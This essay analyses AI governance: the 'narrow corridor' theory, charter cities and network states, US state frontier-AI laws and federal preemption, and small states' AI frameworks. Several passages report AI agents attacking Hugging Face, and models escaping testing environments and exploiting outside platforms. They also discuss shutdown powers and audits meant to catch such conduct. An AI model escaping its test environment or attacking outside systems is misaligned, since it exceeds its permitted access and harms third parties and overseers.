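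Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, ask how a free country could avoid both a despotic state and an "absent" one that cannot protect anybody. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between the two, where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches highly skilled adults at most mental work, could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

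Perfect enforcement of the law could lead to despotism. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla disable a feature that let its cars roll slowly through empty junctions with stop signs. Many human drivers do the same, and police officers usually ignore it. Software makes every violation visible, and laws written with some leniency in mind would become harsh if a government punished them all. Faster adoption of AI outside government could instead lead to an absent state. If billions of AI agents help people arrange their finances in ways the tax office cannot follow, the state may lose its revenue and then its authority.

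Bullock and colleagues propose remedies that all keep the existing state. They want human officials to remain responsible for decisions that AI systems help to make, and they want better technology to protect people's privacy. They also suggest using AI to consult citizens more often, and improving national democracy by trying new methods locally alongside the present system.

Their theory is hard to test because nobody has measured the corridor's edges. A new surveillance law counts as a step towards despotism and a failing tax office as a step towards the absent state, but the paper gives no way to tell how close a country is to either edge. A country could also have both problems at once, if its government watched poor citizens closely but could not control its largest AI companies.

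### People who want new jurisdictions

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in a 2009 talk as a way to reduce poverty. A poor country would set aside empty land, and a country with trusted institutions would act as guarantor and enforce the new city's rules on property, business, policing and courts. People would choose whether to move there. For instance, Canada might guarantee a city in Haiti so that Haitians could live under Canadian-style institutions without emigrating.

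In *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, Lutter recounts two early attempts to create charter cities that failed. Romer met the president of Madagascar in December 2008. The president was also planning to lease an area the size of Connecticut to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years, which led to riots. Guards shot 28 marchers dead, and the president resigned soon afterwards. Honduras passed a charter city law in 2011, but Romer left the project a year later. The government had not legally created the transparency commission on which it had promised him a role, and a state agency had signed a deal with a private company. The Honduran Supreme Court then ruled against the law. Honduras passed a revised version in 2013, after the judges who had opposed the first one had lost their seats, and the Próspera zone later developed under it.

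Lutter's best example of a successful zone is Shenzhen. It had about 30,000 residents in 1980 and attracted more than half of all foreign investment in China in 1981, its first year as a special zone. Within four years, the government began to extend similar policies to 14 coastal cities, and later to much of the country. Sarah Moser, a researcher at McGill University who replied to Lutter, objects that foreign companies wanted access to China's enormous market, which a zone in a small country could not offer. The national government also created Shenzhen's zone, supervised it and copied what worked, so it is better evidence for national experiments than for independent cities.

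Srinivasan, a technology investor, would begin with people instead of land. In *The Network State* (2022) he describes an online community that forms around a shared moral cause, learns to act together, and builds trust by meeting in person. Its members then pool money to buy houses, land and eventually towns in several countries. The community publishes a count of its members, income and property, and when these are large enough it asks existing states for diplomatic recognition. One of his examples is a community that rejects the FDA's authority over medicines. Srinivasan also predicts that the United States will slide into disorder while China tightens control, and he presents network states as an alternative to both. He discusses AI only briefly in the book. In later writing he has argued that many AI systems will compete and that no single one will dominate.

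In March 2023, while campaigning to return to the presidency, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten new "freedom cities" on federal land. Wired reported in March 2025 that the Freedom Cities Coalition had been meeting officials in his administration. The group hoped companies in these cities could run anti-ageing trials and construct nuclear reactors and other buildings without the usual federal approvals. As of early December 2026, no freedom city appears to have received a charter. The most ambitious exemptions would need approval from Congress, and the incoming Democratic majorities are unlikely to grant them.

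| Writer or campaign | Prediction or proposal | Role of AI | Rules or powers that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond (2023) | Prediction he wants to avoid | Central | Private companies take over courts, policing and product safety |
| Suleyman | Prediction he wants to avoid | Central | He would add licences and audits for developers |
| Sims | Prediction he fears | Central, with drones | Strong states expand surveillance; weak states lose control |
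| Bullock and colleagues | Warning, with reforms to existing states | Central | How agencies use AI, protect privacy and consult citizens |
| Romer | Proposal | None | Property, business, policing and courts |
| Srinivasan | Proposal, with a prediction | Minor | Money, medicines, or whatever the community's cause requires |
| Freedom cities campaign | Proposal | Minor | Drug trials, nuclear reactors and construction |

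None of the three original proposals covers how developers should test, secure or release frontier models. Freedom cities could still matter to AI companies, because data centres need land and electricity. But American developers don't need federal permission to train or release a model, so a freedom city would have no such requirement to waive. If Congress made testing before release compulsory, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, an exemption would be very valuable to developers.

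### Small polities and war

Hammond thinks a world of small, competing jurisdictions would not last. The strong would conquer the weak, and the rest would merge with their neighbours, harmonise their laws and sign treaties to protect themselves. Europe went through a similar process on the way from feudalism to nation-states. Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager, and the threat of conquest is part of why he changed his mind.

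Some defence costs depend little on population. If adequate protection against drones cost $5 billion a year, a country of 10 million people would pay $500 per person, while a city of 500,000 would pay $10,000. The real gap would be smaller because a compact city has less ground to cover, but drones launched from a single truck may be able to reach its port, power station and data centre.

Small states have done better than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, many of them tiny. In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain why. A large country offers a bigger market and cheaper defence per person, but it also has to impose one policy on people who want different things. When trade is free and war is unlikely, a small country can sell to a large market without being large itself. Companies in Luxembourg, for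 example, can sell to all of Europe, and NATO protects the country.

The reply works for a small state that others recognise and defend. A network state would have neither recognition nor defence until late in Srinivasan's plan, and its scattered houses would be subject to the laws and police of the countries they stood in. Free trade in AI is also less secure than free trade in steel. Hammond himself prefers Switzerland as a model of decentralisation. Its 26 cantons have a great deal of autonomy but share an army, a currency and a federal court.

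### Borrowed land and borrowed models

A charter city depends on its host country for more than land. Lutter acknowledges that it needs a law to create it and the host's continued consent, and Moser adds transport, telecommunications, security and stable financial markets. Her main example is Forest City, a development for 700,000 people that a Chinese company began to build on artificial islands in Malaysian waters. The developer had negotiated unusual privileges, but then an opposition leader who called the project a form of colonialism became prime minister. In 2024 Srinivasan opened his Network School in the half-empty development. Its members live and study together there, and they need Malaysian visas.

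Investors can reduce this risk by relying on treaties that let them claim compensation, as Próspera's have done. A stable, rich host would also be less likely to reverse its decision, but such a country has less reason to exempt a zone from its laws.

A sovereign city would still need other countries' technology. American companies design most advanced AI chips, Taiwanese factories make them, and the US government decides who may buy many of them. It can also cut off access to finished models. If a city's clinics had relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, they would have lost the model for more than two weeks without notice or a hearing.

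The best answer to this is open-weight models, which a city can copy and keep. No foreign supplier can switch off a copy on the city's own computers. In Hammond's forecast, the richer neighbourhoods own computing clusters, though as insurance against network outages. The city would still need replacement chips and electricity, and it might have to accept somewhat weaker models. That may be acceptable for clinics and schools, but running its own models would not give the city any control over the companies at the frontier.

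### Who can leave, and who can vote

Srinivasan answers complaints about democracy by saying that everyone in a network state has chosen to join, whereas in elections 51% of voters can impose a government on the other 49%. In Romer's original plan, people also consented mainly by moving to the city, and the guarantor's officials would answer to voters in their own country.

But a newcomer can compare cities more easily than a resident can leave one. If moving away would cost a family $20,000 in lost wages, fees and school places, the city's owner can make the family almost $20,000 worse off before leaving becomes worthwhile. Children born in the city have not consented to its rules. A programmer who works online can move in a week, but a care worker may have no savings and no visa for anywhere else. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, likes the idea of network states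 but wrote in 2022 that Srinivasan gives founders too large a role. He also worried that the new communities might serve mainly the wealthy.

Hammond lists freedom from some legal limits among the advantages of private government, and he thinks competition, reputation and contracts make companies easier to trust. American courts may not allow company towns that much freedom. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a town owned by a shipbuilding company could not punish a Jehovah's Witness for handing out religious literature on its streets. The ruling protects speech but does not give residents a vote on how the company spends their rent.

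The UAE shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of a rich society without political equality. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who cannot vote and usually have to leave if they lose their job and do not find another. When Forethought's interviewer asked Hammond about guest workers, he said their conditions were better than in some other Gulf countries and called the UAE very westernised. This comparison with its neighbours doesn't show whether the UAE is a good model for other places. Fair Observer's *FO Talks* describes a similar hierarchy in Kuwait, where about 1.5 million citizens benefit from oil wealth and a much larger migrant population does most of the work.

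The economist Glen Weyl defended the Gulf system in 2018, arguing that Gulf states do more to reduce global inequality than rich democracies do because they admit so many poor workers, who earn far more there than they could at home. If AI took over that work, however, the Gulf states would have little reason to admit these workers, who have no vote they could use to claim a share of the wealth.

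A listener who commented on the interview was more troubled by the UAE's conduct abroad. A well-run small state can be pleasant to live in and still do great harm to people elsewhere. The listener pointed to the UAE's probable support for the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war that massacred people in the city of El Fasher, killing around 60,000 by some estimates. The UAE denies arming the militia, but a UN panel of experts called the allegations credible in 2024.

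AI developers could create the same problem without meaning to. The owner of a private city profits from whatever raises land values there. Lutter says this is why a private developer would pay for good government, and that land in Chicago became more than 30,000 times as valuable in the city's first hundred years. A rich AI laboratory would raise rents too, even if its models endangered people on other continents. In Hammond's last scene, the engineers of Solano County know that their experiment may be dangerous, and nobody outside the county has any say in it.

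A free city could respond by requiring its laboratories to carry insurance, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe. A treaty that let outside inspectors examine the city's models and stop a dangerous one would protect outsiders much better. However, a larger authority would then hold the power to stop a model, and the city would be independent in everything except the most dangerous AI.

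## US states as regulators of frontier AI

American states can regulate AI before Congress does, and several have. They are the largest real test of whether smaller jurisdictions act sooner, although California is itself large, with about 39 million people. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based there. A new free city would have to enforce its rules without those advantages.

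| Bill | Introduced | Signed | Duties begin | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
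| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | By September 2026 | Probably not before January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with independent audits |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never (planned for February 2026, then June 2026) | Prevention of algorithmic discrimination |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation, some human review |

California's SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature and came into force three months later. Counting from its failed predecessor, SB 1047, California took 23 months to get an enforceable law on frontier models, while the EU took 63. California started nearly three years after the EU but could fine developers seven months earlier.

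Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers in all four states, so a bill needs approval from fewer institutions with widely differing views than it would in Washington. But California's Democratic governor still vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado never enforced its first AI law, which it had passed in about five weeks.

### From liability to disclosure

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The first, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to build the ability to shut it down promptly and to write a safety and security protocol. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of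 up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and a prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, after taking comments from reviewers with views as different as those of Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan.

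Under the "trust but verify" approach it outlined, companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). The paper presents this as a way out of the evidence dilemma, since the disclosures should help legislators write better rules later.

SB 53 put much of this into law. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers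 must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat.

The law doesn't set a safety standard, so a company that publishes an unambitious framework and follows it has mostly complied. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's heavier duties.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than SB 53's, and created an oversight office inside its financial regulator. Illinois also built on SB 53 but added independent audits, which SB 1047 would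 have required.

### Learning or lobbying

The main evidence that legislators learned something is the timing. SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and Wiener added the disclosure duties about three weeks after the experts reported. Disclosure is also a reasonable first step for a legislature that knows less than the companies.

Lobbying explains some of the details better. In July 2025, the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation and protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers, according to a California Legislature committee analysis (2025). By September, legislators had amended the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a later California Legislature analysis (2025), which mentions protection only for employees. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends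 updates to that definition, which the legislature can ignore. It is hard to see what anyone could have learned about contractors in two months to justify leaving them out, and the state's own advisers recommended protecting them in November 2026.

The two explanations are hard to separate because states and companies draw on the same few experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, and an adviser to Singer and colleagues has moved to OpenAI. These moves do not show that either person was biased. But when New York copies California's text partly because companies prefer a single set of duties, we learn little from the copying about whether those duties work.

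### Colorado's first law

Colorado's Act covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, so it was not really a frontier AI law. It required companies that build or use such software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers and technology companies objected, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 when they could not agree on changes.

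In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law. The company argued that having to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" would compel its speech by forcing it to redesign the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's view of fairness. The Justice Department joined the case 15 days later. This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

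A federal magistrate judge then suspended enforcement without ruling the law unconstitutional. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains that the order recorded an agreement under which xAI would wait for the state's final regulations before seeking an injunction, and the attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on that request.

The legislature replaced the law within two weeks, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must tell people before they use an automated system in an important decision and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can ask for corrections and, in some cases, a human review, but they cannot sue under the statute. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies sometimes get 60 days to fix a violation first (National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI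 Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in October, when the attorney general was preparing a hearing on the regulations. If the agreement with xAI carries over to the new law, companies will have these duties from 1 January, but nobody will be able to enforce them.

The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, described himself as "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The law burdened thousands of local employers as well as AI developers, and legislators had been trying to rewrite it long before xAI sued, so the episode does not prove that a state of six million people cannot resist a large developer allied with the president. But the lawsuit did make it easier for the law's opponents to delay it.

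### Newsom's second expert report

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. The law sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and the attack injured nobody. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules within two months, including a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

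The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced it on 18 November. The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

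CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep the laboratories happy to get more work. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure.

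Officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu, says the order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger passed.

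Anthropic's draft federal bill would do the opposite, requiring the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. Suppose a court takes five days to decide and a shutdown costs $50 million a day. Acting first on a false alarm would cost $250 million. If there is a 5% chance that the model will cause $10 billion of damage in those five days, waiting has an expected cost of $500 million, so California's sequence is better. At 1%, the expected cost of waiting is only $100 million, and the judge should go first. The choice depends on how well officials can estimate such probabilities, and California's emergency office has far more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI.

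A shutdown power also depends on someone noticing the danger. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until about a week after it ended, so a shutdown order would have come too late. Faster incident reports would not have helped much either, because a company has to discover an incident before it can report it. The proposed continuous testing might have helped more if the testers had been watching the agents' network traffic.

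The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included two of the main ideas, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A legislature that waits until AI agents break into companies loses time it could have spent training inspectors, although Newsom's defenders could say that no such break-ins were happening in 2024.

None of the recommendations is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If that bill takes as long as SB 53 did, it will take effect in January 2028. The state could move much faster, because California laws can take effect immediately if two thirds of each chamber agree.

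### Attempts at preemption

Congress could end all these experiments by preemption, replacing state law with national law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Support for state regulation was weaker than that margin suggests, because senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the night before, and some who voted to remove the moratorium still wanted preemption in another form.

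House Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, an attempt that Kleinman criticises in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needed courts or Congress to override them, and the Colorado case was the first result.

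A more serious proposal was the June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat. It would let states regulate how people use AI but bar them for three years from regulating how companies build it. In exchange, large developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The federal testing centre would get $300 million over three years, about ten times its present annual budget. Unless Congress renewed them, the audits would expire together with the block on state laws, and states might have nothing ready to replace the federal requirements.

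Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These are the core of SB 53 and of the changes Newsom now wants. The draft borrows some language from California, including the threshold for a catastrophe. It would also let developers pay their auditors directly, as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

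Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Anthropic could argue that its bill is the strong law, so the two don't strictly conflict and the dispute is about how strong the bill is. Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns than the FRONTIER Act, a later bill by Obernolte and Trahan. He thinks this may be justified, because a president who disliked one company could abuse those powers.

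thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, is much harsher. He thinks Anthropic is trying to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws, and offers transparency with little enforcement in return. He infers the motive from the text, and he wrote before he had read the whole bill. But the exchange he describes is real, because the draft gives up state rules that already exist for federal ones that an unsympathetic administration might not enforce.

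### One national rule or a federal floor

One argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so states that test it separately duplicate one another's work. Technology groups also argue that complying with different state rules costs companies too much.

How much developers have to spend to comply with differing state laws depends on the kind of rule. A developer that reports every incident within 24 hours satisfies both California and New York, so different deadlines are mostly a nuisance. But if one state requires developers to keep records of users' conversations for five years and another requires them to delete the records after one year, no company can comply with both. Two states' auditors could also disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The case for a single rule therefore becomes stronger as states move from requiring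 disclosure to setting safety standards and deciding whether models can be released.

A federal floor would set national minimum duties and let states add to them. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as "a floor, not a ceiling". The main advantage is that California could still act if the federal law were weak or unenforced, which is a realistic concern under a president who prefers self-policing.

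A federal floor that states can exceed would also give more officials the power to stop a safe model by mistake. Suppose a federal and a state regulator each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of stopping a safe one. If they judge independently and either can stop a model, the chance of missing a dangerous model falls to 9%, but the chance of stopping a safe one rises to 19%. In practice they would rely on much of the same evidence, so both figures would be closer to those for one regulator. A floor is therefore most attractive for irreversible harms, where missing a danger is much worse than stopping a safe model.

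A three-year freeze starting in 2026 would have come too early for a policy tournament like Callander and Harstad's, because it would have stopped the New York and Illinois laws before they could produce results.

### Laws made by other people's voters

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks states should not run these experiments. In his article for The Regulatory Review, he argues that the Constitution bars a state from governing people outside its borders, and that a state rule on training in effect does this. He says neither good intentions nor inaction by Congress creates an exception. In his view, legislators who say they are protecting the nation are admitting that they want to govern people who never elected them. He proposes that companies test policies instead, partly in regulatory sandboxes.

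The main constitutional defence of state AI laws that affect developers elsewhere is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 decision that upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. All nine justices rejected the pork producers' claim that the Constitution almost always forbids state laws that in practice control business in other states. The justices were mainly concerned with discrimination, such as a rule that favours local farmers. California's SB 53 treats a developer in Texas like one in San Francisco, so it looks safe on this point.

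*Ross* does not protect every state AI law. The justices split 5 to 4 on whether the pork producers could pursue their claim that the law burdened interstate commerce too heavily, and six thought courts could still strike down a neutral law on that ground. A developer would have a better case against a law that capped its research than against one that required it to publish a document.

Frazier's objection also has less force against California than against New York or Illinois. When California regulates OpenAI and Anthropic, it regulates companies with headquarters in the state, even if their customers live elsewhere. New York can regulate them mostly because they offer their models to New Yorkers. California's rules affect people in other states much as Delaware's company law affects shareholders throughout the country, and few people consider Delaware's law unconstitutional.

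State regulation still affects people who cannot vote on it. If California ordered a model shut down, a hospital in Ohio that relied on it could lose access, and Ohio's voters could not remove the official responsible. They do elect members of Congress, who can override California's law, but people in Kenya or Brazil have no such remedy. Frazier's alternative, private governance, is weaker on this point because customers in Ohio have even less say in a developer's internal policy than in a federal law. He acknowledges that private governance tends to work only in competitive markets, and very few companies make frontier models.

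### Enforcement and results

Of the five laws that governors signed, only SB 53 had clearly come into force by early December 2026, and no penalty under it had become public. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI denied the accusation. Outsiders could make it because the framework was public, which is a benefit of disclosure, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

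In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, though a ruling could take years. Suing over harm after it has happened is closer to the liability approach of SB 1047 than to SB 53's system of published frameworks.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced risk. Newsom's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, even though SB 53 was in force. But models also became more capable, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the law, so the count does not show that it failed. Comparing California with other states would not isolate the law's effect, since people everywhere use the same models. The largest developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to,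 so the law may mainly have made it harder for them to abandon their promises quietly.

The incident reports could provide evidence if they show that companies found problems earlier or changed a release because of what they found. The public cannot see those reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. If companies have reported few incidents, the first summary will be hard to interpret, because either better safety or the narrow definition of an incident could explain the low number.

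## Evidence from small states, special zones and sandboxes

Small states, special zones and regulatory sandboxes have a longer record than the new American state laws, but most of it concerns identity cards, payment apps, gene therapies and self-driving cars, and hardly any concerns frontier models. No city-state, zone or sandbox appears to have made a frontier developer change or withhold a model. These cases can still show whether small jurisdictions act sooner and whether acting sooner benefited anyone.

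### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore writes a new framework for each new kind of AI. It published one for traditional AI in 2019, revised it in 2020, and added one for generative AI in May 2024. On 22 January 2026 it launched a third, for AI agents, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the world. OpenAI had released Operator, a web-browsing agent, a year earlier.

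The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes four kinds of advice. Companies should limit what an agent can do and which data it can reach, decide which steps need a person's approval, test the agent throughout its use, and train the people who work with it. For example, a shop might let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 but require an employee to handle larger ones. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following this advice is voluntary, although companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

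So far Singapore has mostly been quick at writing guidance, which large countries can also do quickly. The American standards institute published its own guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024, two months after Singapore's framework. Singapore had a clearer lead on agents, since the American testing centre only announced a standards initiative for them in February 2026. A lead of a few months in voluntary guidance is weak evidence about whether a small state could impose binding rules on a developer.

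Six months after the launch, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, also admitted that the risks from agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). By October the government was reviewing its frameworks again and running trials, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). This is a fairly pure case of Collingridge's dilemma, because the government could get almost any law through parliament within weeks but lacks the knowledge to act early.

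In November a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and what it may do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government supports the aim but has not decided whether it needs a registry. Meanwhile, the central bank is working with financial institutions on a system that would check an agent's authority before a payment goes through. Another agency is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. Both projects could be very useful, and if foreign companies adopted the resulting standards, Singapore would have influenced companies it has no power to compel. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies that follow the frameworks have fewer accidents than those that ignore them.

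When Singapore does want a binding rule, it can pass one very quickly. In September 2024 the government introduced a ban on realistic AI-generated fakes of election candidates, and parliament passed it 36 days later. The People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, held more than four fifths of the elected seats. A large country with a similarly dominant party could probably have done the same, so the case is better evidence for the effect of party control than for the effect of size.

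Singapore has also made and corrected mistakes quickly. In 2020 ministers assured the public that the government would use data from its pandemic contact-tracing app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Within a month parliament had limited police access to investigations of serious crimes. That was impressively fast, although the new law still allowed some of the uses ministers had originally ruled out.

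### Size, wealth and capacity

Singapore has a small population, but it is also rich and has a capable, well-paid civil service. Comparing it with other small states helps a little to separate the effects of these advantages. The figures for output per person are rounded and are for 2024.

| | Population | Output per person | Who governs | What it tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | $90,000 | The same party since 1959 | Voluntary frameworks |
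| UAE | 11 million | $50,000 | Hereditary rulers | Temporary licences |
| Malta | Under 0.6 million | $43,000 | Two parties that alternate | Voluntary certification |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | $31,000 | Changing coalitions | Digital identity and data exchange |

Estonia is the poorest of the four and has frequent changes of government, but it has one of the most advanced digital administrations in the world. Its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road since 2001. Each agency keeps its own database and answers requests from the others. For many of their records, citizens can see online which officials have viewed them. A country therefore doesn't need wealth or one-party rule to build a capable digital state, though Estonia has needed more than twenty years to do it.

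The system was seriously tested in August 2017, when Czech researchers told Estonia about a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon. An attacker could use the public part of a card's digital key to calculate the secret part, and then impersonate the card's owner. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw. The government told the public within a week, developed a repair people could install from home, and suspended the unsafe certificates on 3 November. Spain suspended the certificates on its affected cards that month too, so Estonia's size did not make it much faster. But Estonians used their cards to sign contracts, see medical records and vote, and the country kept these services working.

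Estonia had neither made the chip nor found the flaw. Its police later claimed €152 million from the cards' supplier over security failures and settled for €2.2 million. A small state that bought access to a foreign AI model might have similar trouble getting compensation. Estonia's schools already depend on a foreign model, because a national programme began giving about 20,000 pupils access to ChatGPT in 2025. Estonia also cannot write its own rules for the companies that make such models, since the EU's AI Act covers them.

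The UAE concentrates more authority than any of the others. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and a 2018 law allows its cabinet to issue temporary licences for technologies that existing laws do not cover. The scheme, called RegLab, opened in January 2019, and the country issued its first national licence for self-driving cars four and a half years later, in July 2023. A ruler can approve a licence quickly, but officials still need time to assess whether the cars are safe.

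The UAE's outcomes are also hard to judge, because no elected opposition or free press can report on a trial that went wrong. Its authority abroad is limited. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, wanted American chips and investment, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024.

Malta tried to attract blockchain companies by regulating them before anyone else did. In July 2018, its parliament passed three laws, one of which created an authority to certify "innovative technology arrangements". The authority at first certified blockchain platforms and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreements automatically), and it extended the scheme to AI in 2019. Applicants had to hire an approved auditor and keep a "forensic node", a record of the system's activity that would let investigators reconstruct a failure.

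This was a sensible design, and something like the forensic node could be useful for AI agents. But no more than a handful of firms appear to have completed the certification. It was voluntary and fairly expensive, and customers in other countries had no reason to ask for it. Malta also had trouble attracting companies. Its prime minister welcomed Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in March 2018, but in February 2020 Malta's financial regulator announced that Binance was not authorised to operate there. Malta's early legislation achieved little because a certificate from a small country is valuable only if buyers, insurers or larger regulators recognise it.

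### Why Shenzhen is hard to copy

Shenzhen is the usual example of a successful special zone, but the average zone has real but much smaller benefits. In 2013 the economist Jin Wang compared Chinese municipalities that received zones at different times. She found that a zone raised foreign investment per person by about 22%, and that later zones gained less than early ones.

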